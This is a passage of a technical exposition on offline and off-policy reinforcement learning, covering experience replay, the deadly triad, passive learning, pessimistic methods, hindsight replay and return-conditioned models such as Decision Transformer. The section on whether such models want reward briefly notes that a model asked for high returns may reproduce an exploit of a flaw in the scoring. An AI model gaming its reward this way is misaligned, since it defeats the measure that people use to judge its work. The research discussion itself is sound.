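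During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 so that the same settings would work across games with very different scores. The network therefore cannot learn to prefer a large bonus to a small one, though it can learn to collect more bonuses. The gradient also treats the target as a constant. In the example, raising the estimate for S or lowering the estimate for M would shrink the error on "left", but holding the target constant rules out the second. Only the prediction for the recorded action moves towards the target, apart from side effects on other estimates that depend on the same weights.

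Those side effects can also move the target, because the same network produces both the estimate and the target. The 2015 version of DQN therefore computes targets with a separate target network, a copy of the main one that stays fixed between periodic updates.

Taking a maximum also tends to inflate the targets. Suppose two actions in the next state are both worth 0, but each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The higher estimate is 1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so the maximum averages 0.5. The action that leads to this state then gets credit for an estimation error. Double Q-learning, which Liu and Murphy both describe, reduces the bias by using one network to pick the best next action and another to rate it.

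### Choosing which experience to replay

*Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) replaced DQN's uniform sampling with a rule that favours steps with large prediction errors, whether or not they brought reward. A reward that the network already predicts correctly produces no error, so the algorithm rarely replays it. The algorithm replays an unrewarded step much more often if it leads to an unexpectedly good or bad state.

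Schaul and colleagues' motivating example is a chain of states in which one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other ends the episode, with a single reward at the far end. In a chain of 16 states, random play succeeds about once in 65,000 attempts, so the agent has one useful episode among a very large number of similar failures. Replaying the most useful step each time made learning exponentially faster than choosing steps at random. An agent cannot know in advance which step is most useful, so they used the size of the error instead.

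In the main variant of prioritized experience replay, the chance of replaying a step is proportional to its error raised to the power 0.6. A step with an error of 1 is about 16 times as likely to be replayed as one with an error of 0.01. Because this changes the mix of data, the algorithm also scales down the updates from steps it samples often. This correction is partial at first, so the step with the larger error still has about five times as much weight, relative to the other step, as it would under uniform sampling. The correction becomes complete at the end of training.

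A second variant ranks steps by error. Adding it to DQN improved DQN's score on 41 of 49 Atari games and raised the median from 48% to 106%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. The main variant gave a smaller gain over double Q-learning, raising the median from 111% to 128% over 57 games.

Prioritised replay can still miss combinations like the one in the previous example, because it updates a step's recorded error only when it replays that step. If it last replayed "left" before learning about "go", the recorded error for "left" is 0, so the step has a low priority although its true error is now 9. Schaul and colleagues suggest also raising the priority of the step that came just before a surprising one, but this would not help the first agent's step from S, because the step before "go" belongs to the second agent. Prioritised sweeping, an older method that Murphy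 describes, raises the priority of every action known to lead to M, but it needs a model of the environment to find those actions.

### How old should the data be?

A larger buffer holds more varied experience, but also older experience, from policies that may have little in common with the current one. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) tried to separate these effects in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*. They measured the age of the data as the number of network updates since the agent collected it, and the replay ratio as the number of updates per step of play. DQN usually has a buffer of a million steps, a maximum age of 250,000 updates and a replay ratio of 0.25.

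Most of the tests ran Rainbow, an extended DQN, on 14 Atari games. The version tested adds prioritised replay, a different optimiser, predictions of the whole distribution of returns, and multi-step returns, which count several recorded rewards before using an estimate. Every agent received the same number of updates. The table gives some of the results as median changes from the usual settings.

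| Steps in buffer | Age of oldest data, in updates | Replay ratio | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 0.25 | −32% |
| 1 million | 250,000 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 million | 2.5 million | 0.25 | +29% |
| 1 million | 25,000 | 0.025 | +17% |
| 1 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 | −57% |
| 10 million | 250,000 | 0.025 | +18% |

With the buffer size fixed at a million steps, agents with newer data did better, and Fedus and colleagues conclude that learning from more on-policy data may improve performance. But the agent with the newest data also played ten times as much as the standard one, and the agent with the oldest data a tenth as much. In the first three rows, where all the agents played the same amount, the one with the largest buffer and the oldest data did best. Old data therefore doesn't seem to do much harm in itself, at least to Rainbow, and it can even help when rewards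 are rare. With ten million steps in the buffer, restricting the data to newer policies hurt performance on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where agents seldom find any reward.

Plain DQN gained nothing from a tenfold larger buffer. Fedus and colleagues added Rainbow's components to DQN one at a time, and only multi-step returns let it benefit from the larger buffer. Rainbow without them stopped benefiting. This is odd, because multi-step returns are not correct for off-policy data. In the example, a two-step return from S includes the first agent's decision to wait, so "left" gets 0 instead of 9. The agents that benefited most from large buffers were therefore partly crediting actions for what the old policy did next, as REINFORCE does. Fedus and colleagues could only partly explain the benefit. Multi-step returns are noisier, and larger buffers seem to reduce the effect of that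 noise, but some of the gain remained in less random versions of the games.

Later work has made much higher replay ratios practical. REDQ, as Murphy describes it, trains a group of networks and counters overestimation by using the lowest estimate from a random subset of them in its targets. It makes many updates per step of play, which Murphy calls critical to learning from little data. This doesn't contradict the 2020 results, because Fedus and colleagues fixed the number of updates, so a higher ratio meant less play. REDQ is designed to learn as much as possible from each step of play.

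### When estimates feed on themselves

Replaying old data is riskier when a network also bootstraps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a two-state problem devised by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. A single weight w determines both value estimates, w for the first state and 2w for the second. The first state leads to the second and every reward is zero, so the correct weight is w = 0.

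Suppose the data contains only the step out of the first state. With a discount of 0.9, its target is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which is higher than the current estimate, w, if w is positive. The update raises w, which also raises the estimate for the second state and therefore the next target. If w starts at 1 and the step size is 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, so after a hundred updates w is about 2,200. The estimates keep rising although the agent has never received a reward.

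Textbooks call the three ingredients of this failure the deadly triad. One is function approximation, which makes the estimates share weights. In a table, raising the first estimate would leave the second unchanged. Another is bootstrapping. A learner that trained on the actual returns would have only zeros as targets. The third is off-policy data. In the full example the second state mostly leads back to itself, so an agent learning from its own behaviour would visit it often, and each visit would pull w back towards zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that DQN combines all three. But on-policy training can diverge too, and *Learning to Play* cites an example.

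In practice, the failure is usually milder. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN variants with 336 combinations of settings on 57 Atari games. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, no true value could exceed 100. Estimates often exceeded that limit, sometimes rising above a million, but they never grew without bound and typically came back down. Plain Q-learning exceeded the limit in 61% of runs, against about 10% for double Q-learning with a target network. Stronger prioritisation, which moves the data further from what the agent would experience, raised the rate for plain Q-learning from 52% to 77%. Counting ten recorded rewards before bootstrapping, instead of one, cut that rate from 94% to 21%.

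A target network slows the growth in the two-state example but doesn't stop it. Murphy reports a 2024 proof that off-policy learning with neural networks can converge if the last layer's weights stay bounded, the layer before it is wide enough, and the network normalises the inputs to that last layer. These conditions keep every estimate within a fixed range.

### From better predictions to different actions

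Suppose the bin robot's trash and lid features, with activities of 1 and 0.2, feed directly into the estimate for closing the gripper. A Q-learning update then changes their weights by

α × error × 1 and α × error × 0.2

The split is five to one, as it was for REINFORCE, but the update no longer includes the factor 1 − π(B), so the learner's probability of choosing the action doesn't matter. If the outcome was better than predicted, the update strengthens the connections and also trains earlier layers to respond more strongly where that would raise the estimate. If the outcome was worse than predicted, the same connections weaken, even if the step earned a reward.

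The update therefore strengthens a feature's contribution to a prediction of return. This may not change behaviour in the state where it happens. A feature that detects a winning position in a game might add 3 to the estimate for every available action, which leaves their order unchanged. Its main effect is on choices made earlier in the game, because an action that leads to such a position now has a higher target. In the same way, what the network learned about M in the example changed what the agent did in S.

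The greedy choice depends only on which estimate is highest, so a tiny correction can switch the agent to another action, and even a large error doesn't affect the choice if it shifts every estimate equally. In some of van Hasselt and colleagues' runs, the estimates were around 1,000, ten times the highest possible return, but the agent still played reasonably well, apparently because the estimates ranked the actions in roughly the right order. Choosing actions by their predicted return may not amount to reward-seeking, since a network can predict the return without representing the process that computes it.

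## Can an agent learn as well from another agent's actions as from its own?

A neural network trained by ordinary Q-learning on data that comes entirely from one other agent usually ends up performing much worse than that agent, even when the two have the same design and train on exactly the same data. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested this in detail in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They took the idea from a 1963 psychology experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where the pair moved. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

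### Two agents, one set of data

In Ostrovski and colleagues' tandem experiments, both agents use Double DQN, which is DQN with double Q-learning. They have the same network design and settings but different random starting weights. The active agent plays the game and stores its latest million steps in a replay buffer. Both agents then train on the same batches in the same order. The passive agent plays only in tests and never learns from those games. Training lasts 200 rounds of a million steps each.

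Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn well from the same data that the active agent learned from successfully. The same happened on smaller games and control tasks, and with a larger agent called R2D2. The two networks gave similar estimates for the actions the active agent normally took, but their estimates for other actions differed more. After 100 million steps, the two agents' top-rated actions differed in more than 75% of the states in the buffer, averaged over the games. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated the value of some actions, and these overestimates grew during training.

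Both networks learned from the same actions and rewards. But an agent's choice also depends on its estimates for other actions, and if the data contains little information about those, two networks can fit it equally well and still play differently.

### How a correct lesson can produce a wrong action

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call this problem extrapolation error, in which a network gives unrealistic values to actions that are rare or missing in its data.

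Suppose that at one junction going right is worth 5 and going left is worth 2, while at another junction going right is worth −1. A very small network estimates the value of going right as w + u at the first junction and u at the second, and the value of going left at the first junction as w + v. It starts with w = 2, u = 3 and v = 0, so both estimates for the first junction are correct, but the estimate for the second is 3, which is too high.

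If the agent supplying the data always goes right, the only weights that give correct estimates for every recorded action are u = −1 and w = 6. But these weights also raise the estimate for going left at the first junction from 2 to 6, which makes it higher than the estimate for going right, even though the data contain no example of going left.

An agent that chose its own actions would now go left, get 2 instead of the expected 6, and lower its estimate. Overestimating an action can even help such an agent, because it leads the agent to try something new. A passive agent never corrects its estimate, because its data contains no left turns, however long it trains.

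In practice the data contains some left turns, because the active agent explores, but they may contribute little to the loss. If an agent with four actions picks at random on 10% of its steps and otherwise takes its usual action, that action makes up 92.5% of the data for a given state and each of the others 2.5%. With a squared-error loss, an error of 4 on one of the rare actions then adds about as much to the average loss as an error of 0.66 on the usual one.

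### Separating the causes

Bootstrapping was a likely cause of the passive agent's failure, since it can compound a network's errors. Ostrovski and colleagues therefore computed the passive agent's targets from the active agent's networks, so that both agents trained on the same states, actions and numerical targets throughout. The passive network no longer overestimated values compared with the active one, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games, such as Pong, where there are only three actions and a bad one often does little harm. Bootstrapping seems to make the problem worse without being its main cause.

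The range of actions in the data mattered more. When the active agent chose more actions at random, the passive agent's score rose substantially as a fraction of the active agent's. The comparison has to be relative because random actions also hurt the active agent's play. Randomness in the game itself made no clear difference. One version of the Atari games sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose, but this doesn't add new choices to the data. A larger replay buffer for the passive agent helped somewhat, though it mostly delayed the failure.

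The remaining cause is that the network generalises from recorded actions to others. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so too little training was not the problem. Wider networks reduced the gap on small control tasks, while deeper ones increased it. Ostrovski and colleagues also had the passive network copy the active network's estimates for every action, including those the active agent didn't take. This made the gap much smaller and closed it in some games.

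In another test, the passive agent used the first four of the active network's five layers and trained only the last one. It then played as well as the active agent. Ostrovski and colleagues think this works because a network with fewer weights to train is less able to generalise wrongly. It may also help that the active agent's own experience had shaped the shared layers.

### A good agent gets worse

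This happens even when the two agents start with the same weights. In the forked tandem experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues trained an agent normally, made an exact copy and froze the original. The frozen agent kept playing, and the copy trained on the resulting data. At first, the data came from exactly the policy the copy would have followed itself. Yet the copy's play deteriorated quickly in all but the easiest games.

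In a variant, the copy trained on the replay buffer as it stood at the moment of the split. That buffer held data from many recent versions of the agent, and the copy got worse more slowly. The copy also kept its performance better when the frozen agent continued playing but chose more actions at random.

To check whether the maximum in Q-learning's target caused the poor play, Ostrovski and colleagues replaced the algorithm with Sarsa, and then with regression on the returns that followed each recorded action. The regression used neither bootstrapping nor a maximum, and its predictions for the recorded actions became accurate. But an agent that picked the action with the highest prediction still played extremely badly. When the regression started from fresh random weights, the agent never played better than random choice.

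So a network can predict very well how a good player's moves will turn out and still be useless for choosing moves, because choosing also requires predictions about the moves the good player rejected. Choosing well also gets harder as the game goes on, because each mistake can lead to states that the data covers less well, as with the network trained on expert drivers.

Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data. Tests on a set of Atari games and small control tasks can't establish a claim that broad, but the results of the forked experiment are hard to explain without some instability of this kind.

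### A little experience of one's own

Giving the passive agent a fairly small share of its own data can narrow the gap. Ostrovski and colleagues let both agents play and fill separate buffers, then trained the formerly passive agent on a mixture of the two. The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the data was the agent's own, and it disappeared at 50%.

A small share of the agent's own experience can have a large effect because an agent's own play concentrates on the actions it overrates. In the example with four actions, suppose the learner wrongly prefers an action that makes up 2.5% of the other agent's data. If the learner explores at the same rate, that action makes up 92.5% of the learner's own data for the same state. Replacing a tenth of the training data with the learner's own experience more than quadruples the action's share, to 11.5%.

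*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in agents that learn to simulate their environment and train their policies entirely on simulated experience. On 31 robotics and game tasks, agents trained on another agent's data generally did worse than the agent that had collected it, even though facts about how the world works don't depend on who is acting. In a simple maze, the active agent succeeded by following a path through places it had visited a median of 650 times during training, while the agent trained on its data failed on a path through places with a median of 37 visits in that data.

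When Chen and colleagues gave the other agents a simulator equivalent to the active agent's, those agents still fell somewhat behind, so the simulator was only part of the problem. An agent that could collect new experience where its simulator was unreliable caught up with the active agent, using only 6% as many new steps as the original dataset contained.

### Earlier failures and a large success

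Fujimoto and colleagues had already run a tandem experiment on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions that trains one network to estimate values and another to choose the actions with the highest estimates. In every trial, the second agent did much worse than the one collecting the data. Agents also did badly when trained on a million steps of deliberately varied data collected throughout another agent's training. When trained on a million steps from an expert, they quickly learned to take actions that the expert never took, and their value estimates diverged.

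Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, got much better results from a much larger dataset. They recorded every step that DQN agents took while learning 60 Atari games, about 50 million per run, and trained new agents on these recordings alone. The table gives median scores, where 0% is random play and 100% is the fully trained agent that collected the data. Adam is a newer optimiser than the one in the original DQN. QR-DQN predicts the distribution of returns, and REM trains on random mixtures of many value estimates.

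| Agent trained offline | Median score | Games in which it beat the original agent, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Original DQN | 83% | 17 |
| DQN with Adam | 112% | 41 |
| QR-DQN | 119% | 45 |
| REM | 124% | 49 |

When trained on a randomly chosen tenth of the data, QR-DQN and REM still did about as well as the original agent on five games, but their performance fell drastically with a hundredth.

The amount and variety of data probably explain much of the disagreement. The recordings that Agarwal and colleagues used include the original agent's early mistakes as well as its later successes, so they include the results of many bad actions. The tandem agents also eventually saw all of their partner's experience, but the buffer held only the latest million steps at any time. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), all the Atari data came from a single partly trained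 policy, and the standard algorithms again did worse than that policy.

The successful agents also had advantages over the one they beat. They made five times as many updates, and most used better algorithms. In the only comparison of an algorithm with itself, original DQN did worse offline in most games. Nor does Adam remove the tandem effect, since Ostrovski and colleagues found that it improved both agents and left the gap about the same. Agarwal and colleagues also report that performance began to fall after enough offline training. They tested the agents in the real games at intervals and reported their best performance, which someone with only a fixed dataset could not do. The decline fits the conjecture that training on fixed data is unstable, though the results show that an agent can become very good before the decline begins.

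### Pessimism

Most offline learning methods are pessimistic, meaning they exclude or penalise actions that the data covers poorly. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) gives hospital records as an example of where this matters, since testing an algorithm's optimistic estimates on patients could harm them.

Fujimoto and colleagues' method, BCQ, excludes unfamiliar actions. It trains a second network to imitate the actions in the data. In each state, BCQ samples several actions from that network, adjusts them slightly, and takes the one with the highest value according to the Q-network. At the first junction, left would never be a candidate, however high its estimated value. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment with a table of values, this kind of constraint gives a policy at least as good as the behaviour policy from any state in the data.

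Other methods subtract a penalty from each action's estimated value, and the penalty is smaller for actions that appear more often in the data. It might be a constant divided by the square root of the number of times the action appears. Suppose the constant is 5, and the data contains 400 right turns and 4 left turns. An estimate of 5 for going right becomes 4.75, and an estimate of 6 for going left becomes 3.5, so the agent goes right.

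Large networks rarely see exactly the same state twice, so they need a penalty that doesn't rely on counting. Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, is one of the main methods that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* covers. In its usual form, it adds this term to the loss for each recorded action:

α · [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action)]

The sum is over all actions, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is the cross-entropy loss for imitating the recorded action, with the value estimates as logits. If the estimates at the first junction are 5 for right and 6 for left, softmax gives left a probability of 0.73. The term raises the estimate for right and lowers the estimate for left, each with a gradient of magnitude 0.73α.

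CQL performs the ordinary Q-learning update but also strengthens the recorded action because it is in the data, regardless of its reward. Other methods build in imitation differently. TD3+BC adds it to the update of a separate policy network. IQL computes its targets only from actions in the data, with more weight on the better ones, and then imitates those actions more strongly the better they look.

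### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

If a learning rule strengthens actions because they are in the data, its results may not depend much on the rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by giving offline agents the wrong rewards. In one task, the hopper, the true reward at each step is 1 for staying up, plus forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. They replaced the rewards in the data with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true reward multiplied by −1, then scored the trained agents by the true reward.

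The next table gives some results for ATAC, which trains its policy against a deliberately unfavourable value estimate. A score of 0 means random play and 100 means expert play. The walker is a two-legged robot, and the half-cheetah is a running one.

| Data | Average score in the data | Plain imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random policy | 1 | 4 | 19 | 23 | 18 | 31 |
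| Hopper, partly trained policy | 44 | 53 | 88 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopper, many policies from training | 15 | 27 | 99 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| Walker, partly trained policy | 62 | 68 | 86 | 77 | 77 | 73 |
| Half-cheetah, partly trained and expert policies | 64 | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |

In the second row, the agents did slightly better with wrong rewards than with the right ones. The recorded episodes in that dataset lasted an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000. ATAC agents trained on negated rewards stayed upright for an average of 998 steps, even though those rewards penalised staying upright.

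Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call a survival instinct. The hopper's recordings stop when it falls, and the researchers removed the final step of each fall from the data with wrong rewards. Falling therefore takes the agent outside the data, where a pessimistic algorithm assigns low values. The true-reward scores for the hopper and walker in the table also come from data with these final steps removed.

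Suppose every reward is −1 and the discount is 0.99. An agent that stays in the data forever gets a return of −100. If falling ended the episode with no further reward, an ordinary agent would do best to fall at once. But suppose the algorithm assigns a value of −200 to leaving the data, the lowest that Li and colleagues' settings for ATAC allow with these rewards. Leaving after 100 steps is then worth about −137, with about −63 from the steps and −73 from what follows. The agent therefore does better to stay up, even though every step earns a negative reward.

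This requires looking ahead to the results of an action, which plain imitation doesn't do. Imitation copies all the recorded actions, including the ones the pessimistic agent avoids because they led to a fall.

### When it works

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm can learn a nearly optimal policy from wrong rewards if the data has what they call a positive bias. Roughly, this means any policy that stays within the behavior the data covers and scores well on the wrong reward also scores well on the true one. Expert recordings are the extreme case, since the only way to stay within them is to behave like the expert. In the hopper and walker data, the bias arises mostly because falls end episodes early, so longer episodes tend to be better.

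The half-cheetah has no such bias, because all its episodes last 1,000 steps. An agent can run badly and still stay within the data, and on the dataset in the table, wrong rewards gave scores well below plain imitation. The hopper data from many policies contains more ways to stay upright without moving forward well, and scores were again lower with wrong rewards than with the true one. Varied data helped ordinary Q-learning agents learn from other agents' actions, but it makes a pessimistic agent depend more on having the right reward.

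Given wrong rewards, ATAC and a similar method generally did about as well as imitation or better on 15 tasks with a robot arm. In a peg-insertion task, ATAC with negated rewards succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 58% for imitation. Li and colleagues created the bias in these tasks themselves, by marking success as a final state that lasts forever while failed attempts timed out. They note that the original tasks generally lack this bias.

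Some details of the experiments affect how strong their evidence is. For each dataset and kind of reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for the strength of pessimism and kept the one that scored best by the true reward. The agents never trained on that reward, but it influenced which agents appear in the results. Removing the falls also changed the results, raising ATAC's score with the true reward on the random hopper data from 6 to 19, most of the way to its score with zeros.

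The same change explains some failures that look like strong sensitivity to reward. On the walker data in the table, CQL scored 81 with the original data and rewards, and only 2 with zero rewards. It also scored 2 with the true rewards once the falls were removed, so the missing steps were enough to cause the failure.

### Is it only staying close to the data?

One objection is that these agents behave well only because they stay close to what someone has already done. An agent that gives a low value to anything unfamiliar won't exploit a flaw in its reward that nobody exploited in the recordings. But it won't discover a much better way to do the task either, and finding one is often the reason for using reinforcement learning.

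But an agent can stay within its data without copying it. The hopper agents combined recorded actions into runs that lasted more than twice as long as the average recording, and they scored far above plain imitation. They learned this new behaviour without a useful reward, but the novelty was modest. With data from a random policy, the best wrong-reward score in the table was 31. In the hopper data from many policies, which allowed the largest improvement over the recorded behaviour, the true reward added at least 22 points. The objection seems right about discovering new abilities, but an agent can do more by recombining old ones than the objection implies.

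Later work on controlling blood glucose found a similar but weaker effect. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) describes PAINT, an offline method that learns from patients' labels of what they prefer. Reversing some labels did little harm, and performance fell significantly only when all of them were wrong. The paper attributes this robustness partly to pessimism. It also suggests that the standard goals, such as keeping glucose within a healthy range, were probably close to what the demonstrator was already aiming for.

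The same robustness makes faults in the data hard to correct. Li and colleagues warn that if staying within the data leads to bad behaviour, an offline agent may behave badly even with the right reward. They give racial and gender biases as examples, which relabelling the data with a different reward may not remove.

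## Can behaviour be credited for goals it was not pursuing?

An agent can learn from a failed attempt if the learning algorithm treats it as an attempt at a different goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. A standard algorithm learns little except that the shot failed. But the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so hindsight experience replay stores the attempt a second time as if the net had been there.

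### Turning a miss into a success

The method needs an agent that takes its goal as an input alongside the state. Suppose the corridor agent can be told to reach either the top or the bottom, and gets a reward of 0 for a step that reaches the goal and −1 for any other step. It starts in the middle cell with the instruction "bottom", but goes up twice and ends at the top. The algorithm stores both steps under the original instruction, each with a reward of −1. It then stores copies of both steps, changing the instruction to "top" and recalculating the rewards, so the second step gets 0.

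Q-learning can use these copies because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds. Going up from a given cell leads to the same place whatever the agent was trying to reach. As with a changed prompt, the copies are off-policy even if the weights have not changed, because the agent might have acted differently if told to reach the top.

Training on a copy with a different goal can change connections that played no part in the original choice. Suppose one input is on when the goal is "bottom" and another when it is "top". The agent moved with the "bottom" input on, but the copy switches that input off and the "top" input on. The update changes the weight on "top" and leaves the weight on "bottom" alone, so the agent gets better at reaching a goal it wasn't pursuing.

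Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested this on a row of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent gets −1 at every step until the row matches a target. DQN alone solved the task for up to 13 bits, but with hindsight replay it easily solved it for 50, which have about a quadrillion possible arrangements.

They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond the arm's reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. DDPG, the continuous-control algorithm from the earlier hopper experiments, solved none of these tasks on its own but solved all of them almost perfectly with hindsight replay. For the lifting task, half the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper. Performance was best when the substitute goals were places the object reached later in the same episode and each step had four or eight relabelled copies. More copies made performance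 worse, because too few of the steps in the buffer then had their original goals. The lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials on a physical robot, and in all five after retraining with small random errors in the observations.

Relabelling can mislead the agent when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an action throws a ball that lands at random in one of 100 cells, and each attempt has a randomly chosen target cell. The throw hits its original target 1% of the time. But relabelling adds a copy of each throw with the target changed to the cell where the ball landed, so every copy is a success. Across originals and copies together, the throw seems to hit any given target about half the time. *ARCHER* (2018) argues that hindsight replay has a similar bias because it overestimates how likely the relabelled experience is. It proposes weighting real and hindsight rewards differently, and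 reports better results when hindsight successes receive larger rewards.

### Asking for a return

The substitute goal can also be an amount of reward. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposes training a network to obey commands such as "get this much reward within this much time". The training commands are derived from what the agent has already done. If the agent collected 7 points between steps 20 and 50, its action at step 20 is an example of how to respond to "get 7 points in 30 steps". Every pair of times gives another example, so one run of 1,000 steps gives about half a million. When the agent acts, a user can ask for more reward than the agent has achieved before and hope that the network generalises.

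Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a widely known version for offline learning in *Decision Transformer*, using the type of network behind modern language models. During training, the network receives a sequence of states, actions and returns-to-go, and learns only to predict the recorded action. A return-to-go is the total reward from a given step to the end of the recorded episode. In use, a user enters a desired return, and the program subtracts each new reward from that number.

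This training makes every recorded action more likely, however badly it turned out, but mainly when the network's input includes the return that followed. A move that led to a low score therefore teaches the network how to act when the input specifies a low score. REINFORCE uses the reward only to scale the update, and its policy network doesn't take the desired return as an input.

Chen and colleagues trained a network only on random walks through a graph. When prompted for the highest possible return, it produced shortest paths. In another task, an agent had to pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. Random play succeeded 3% of the time. After training on 10,000 random episodes, Decision Transformer succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 13% for the pessimistic method CQL and 2% for plain imitation.

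Imitating only the successful episodes also gave 95%, so the return input may have much the same effect as discarding the unsuccessful ones. On robot-control datasets with plenty of data, imitating the best tenth of the steps, ranked by episode return, scored about as well as Decision Transformer on average. But with only 1% of the recorded Atari data, this kind of filtering did much worse than Decision Transformer. In *Breakout* it scored 29 and Decision Transformer scored 268, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. The return input apparently let the network learn things from poor episodes that helped it play well.

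### Does such a model want reward?

Some researchers say that a return-conditioned model "gets" reward in a way that a policy trained by REINFORCE does not, because the return is part of its input and changing it changes what the model does. Others classify the model as a generative model that produces the kind of behaviour that usually goes with a given label, and say it doesn't want anything.

The agent's behaviour when asked for a low return suggests that it is matching the request rather than pursuing reward. Chen and colleagues varied the requested return over a wide range and found that the achieved return was highly correlated with it on every task. In *Pong* and two of the robot tasks, the match was almost perfect. An agent pursuing reward would not play badly because a user requested a low return, so the preference for a high score belongs to the user.

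The network can still learn something about reward. When Chen and colleagues also trained it to predict returns in the key task, it revised its predictions during the episode, and its attention concentrated on events such as picking up the key. A network trained this way has information about which events lead to reward, which reward-seeking would require. But reward-seeking also requires choosing actions because of a belief about what will be rewarded, and a network can imitate episodes with a given label without that belief. Reward hacking requires less than reward-seeking does. If the highest returns in the data came from exploiting a flaw in the scoring, a request for a high return is likely to reproduce the exploit.

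### A request that only luck can meet

Return-conditioning also differs from maximising reward, as a simple lottery shows. A safe action always gives a reward of 5. A lottery ticket gives 10 once in 100 tries and otherwise nothing, an average of 0.1. The behaviour policy chose each action half the time.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the policy that such training converges to with unlimited data. When someone requests return z in state s, the probability of action a is

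π(a | s, z) = μ(a | s) · P(z | s, a) / P(z | s)

Here μ is the behaviour policy, P(z | s, a) is the chance of getting z after taking action a, and P(z | s) is the overall chance of getting z in the data. For a request of 10, the safe action has probability 0.5 × 0 / 0.005 = 0, and the lottery has probability 0.5 × 0.01 / 0.005 = 1. The model always buys the ticket and earns 0.1 on average, although the safe action would have earned 5. More data doesn't help, because every recorded episode that paid 10 began with buying a ticket, and the formula leaves out the 99 losing tickets for every winning one.

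The learning rules from earlier sections avoid this mistake. Q-learning estimates the two values as 5 and 0.1 and takes the safe action. Even uncorrected REINFORCE, which imitates actions in proportion to their rewards, would choose the safe action 98% of the time.

The lottery is arguably the right choice when the command is a return of 10, since only the lottery ever pays 10. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) formalises the task this way, defining an action's value as the probability that the outcome matches the command. But return-conditioned training can fail even by this standard. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with numbers added, one action pays 1 with probability 0.9 but makes up only 10% of the data, and another pays 1 with probability 0.1 and makes up the other 90%. Each action therefore supplies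 half of the recorded choices that paid 1, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 chooses each action half the time. It gets 1 half the time, when always choosing the first action would get 1 90% of the time.

In the lottery, asking for a return of 5 would solve the problem. In this second example, the only returns in the data are 0 and 1, and asking for either one does not lead to the best policy.

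### When does asking work?

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a guarantee under three conditions. The requested return must appear in the data with some minimum probability α from every starting state. The environment must be nearly deterministic, so that an action's result differs from its usual one with a probability of at most ε. And the request must fall by the amount of each reward received, as it does in Decision Transformer. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts H steps, the average return then falls short of the request by at most

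ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

In a deterministic environment ε is zero, so the model achieves any return it is asked for, including the best possible return if that appears in the data. In the lottery, rescaled so that the top prize is 1, ε is 0.01 and α is 0.005. The bound on the shortfall is then 2.02, which is uninformative because the shortfall can't exceed 1. The model can therefore miss the requested return even in an environment that is 99% predictable, if that return is as rare as the accidents that produce it.

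Return-conditioned methods need data with high returns even when the environment is deterministic. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a deterministic example in which the amount of data needed to beat the behaviour policy grows tenfold with every two steps added to the episode. They also show that these methods can't, in general, combine parts of different episodes. In the earlier example of two agents whose paths crossed at M, Q-learning valued going left from S by combining one agent's step to M with the other's reward of 10. A return-conditioned model has no recorded episode in which going left from S led to 10, so it has no data linking a requested return of 10 to going left. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this the central limitation of the approach and covers several variants that try to reduce it.

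Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, point out that the usual test environments, including Atari and simulated robots, are nearly deterministic and so hide the problem with chance. They built a gambling task like the lottery, with one action that always paid 1 and two gambles that lost money on average. Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 with the best request they tried, while CQL averaged 1. Their own method, ESPER, groups episodes so that an episode's group gives no information about its luck, then labels each episode with its group's average return. In the lottery example, all the tickets would go into one group labelled 0.1, and a request for the highest label would lead to the safe action. ESPER averaged 1 on the gambling task, and beat both other methods at *Connect Four* against an unpredictable opponent and at the puzzle game *2048*.

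### Credit for actions the agent didn't take

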